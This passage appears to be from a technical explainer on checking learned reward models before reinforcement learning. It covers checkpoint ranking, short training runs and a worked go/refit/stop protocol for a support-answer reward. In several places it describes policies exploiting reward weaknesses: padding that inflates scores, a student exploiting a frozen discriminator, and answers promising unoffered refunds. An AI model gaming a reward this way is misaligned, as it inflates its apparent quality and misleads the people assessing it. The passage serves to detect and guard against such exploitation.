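The pairwise measure, which resembles the separation check, gave a perfect score to a reward that strongly encouraged the wrong goal. The policies between the two extremes revealed the fault.

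PPAC doesn't need a reference reward, but it relies on the strong assumptions that the expert is optimal and the estimated action values are accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate estimates are unlikely with little data. They also note that a high score supports the reward only for behaviour similar to that in the attempts provided. They did not test the method on language models.

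A rough equivalent for language models would be to rank several SFT checkpoints and check whether the reward orders them the same way. One would have to establish the ranking independently, because more training doesn't always produce better answers, as with Gemma after SFT in PARED. When Wang and colleagues replaced their own series with checkpoints from adversarial imitation, the scores for the running robot were between 0.95 and 0.98 for the true reward and both rewards with a bonus, so the measure barely distinguished the three rewards.

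### Short training runs with a separate measure of quality

None of these tests covers text that the policy will write only after training has changed it. A short training run can produce such text, but something other than the learned reward must measure the result. For questions with definite answers, this measure can be accuracy on held-out questions, as in Fanconi and colleagues' experiments. For open-ended requests, the trained policy can be compared with the original by people, or by a language model that played no part in computing the reward.

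Zeng and colleagues used two such measures in their summarising experiment. A reward model trained on human preferences gave the policy's summaries higher scores over successive rounds, and the policy's win rate against the much larger model that wrote the demonstrations rose from 24% to 33%, as judged by GPT-4o. The win rate is more convincing because the demonstrator had also been trained on human preferences about summaries, so copying its habits might raise the reward model's scores without making the summaries better.

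Wang and colleagues point out that unstable training or wrong settings can make a good reward look poor. A control run with the same settings and a simple reward, such as the average of two quality ratings, helps to distinguish these problems from a bad reward. If the control policy improves and the policy trained on the learned reward doesn't, the learned reward is probably at fault. If neither improves, the settings or the starting model are more likely the cause.

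A short run can also end before the policy has found a weakness in the reward. In the text-distillation experiments with a frozen discriminator, the student took a few hundred steps to begin exploiting it, so a run of 50 steps would probably have looked fine. The test also needs enough comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, it needs about 200 decided comparisons, and for a true win rate of 55% it needs about 800.

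### A worked protocol

The protocol below combines these tests and is not an established standard. Its thresholds rest partly on judgement, and a model that gives medical advice would need stricter ones than a writing aid.

Suppose a company has fitted a reward to answers by its best support staff. The reward has a held-out AUC of 0.88, and the company plans to use it for reinforcement learning. "Stop" here means giving up on this reward and either using SFT alone or collecting preferences.

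| Test | Go on | Refit | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad 100 answers and put one error into each of 100 others | Errors lower the score in at least 80 pairs, and padding raises it in at most 20 | Padding often raises the score, or errors often fail to lower it | Errors still make no difference after a change of features |
| Score 3,000 policy answers and read the top 50 | At most two are bad | Many share the same fault | Most are bad, for unrelated reasons |
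| Ask staff to compare the highest-scoring of sixteen answers with a random other one, for 300 prompts | They prefer the highest-scoring answer at least 168 times | They prefer it 133 to 167 times | They prefer it 132 times or fewer |
| Train for 300 steps and obtain 200 decided comparisons with the starting policy | At least 115 wins, with lengths close to the staff's | Quality rises and then falls, or length drifts | No improvement after a refit, although a control run improves |

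The limits of 168 and 115 are the smallest counts that differ from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. A count just below 168 could also justify labelling more pairs before refitting.

Suppose padding raises the score in 85 of the 100 pairs, while errors lower it in 82. The company adds padded answers to the negative examples and refits. The AUC falls to 0.84, but on new answers, padding raises the score in only 12 of 100 pairs. The lower AUC is no reason to go back to the old reward, because length was helping to identify the staff's answers without making them better.

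Staff then read the top 50 answers and find that nine promise refunds the company doesn't offer. Because this is a single fault, the company adds such answers to the negatives, refits and repeats the tests, starting with the edits. Each repetition has to use new prompts, or the company would be choosing the reward on the same examples it uses to test it, as with the 0% false positives in Demo2Reward.

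The next version passes the first two tests, and staff prefer its choice in 181 of the 300 pairs. If the company wanted the reward only for best-of-N, it could start using it now. For reinforcement learning, the company runs the 300 steps, and the trained policy wins 128 of 200 comparisons. Its completions average 240 tokens, compared with 260 for the staff. These results justify a full run, during which the company repeats the same comparisons at intervals and tracks the AUC. If it refits the reward during that run, the repeated comparisons become the main evidence that the reward still works.
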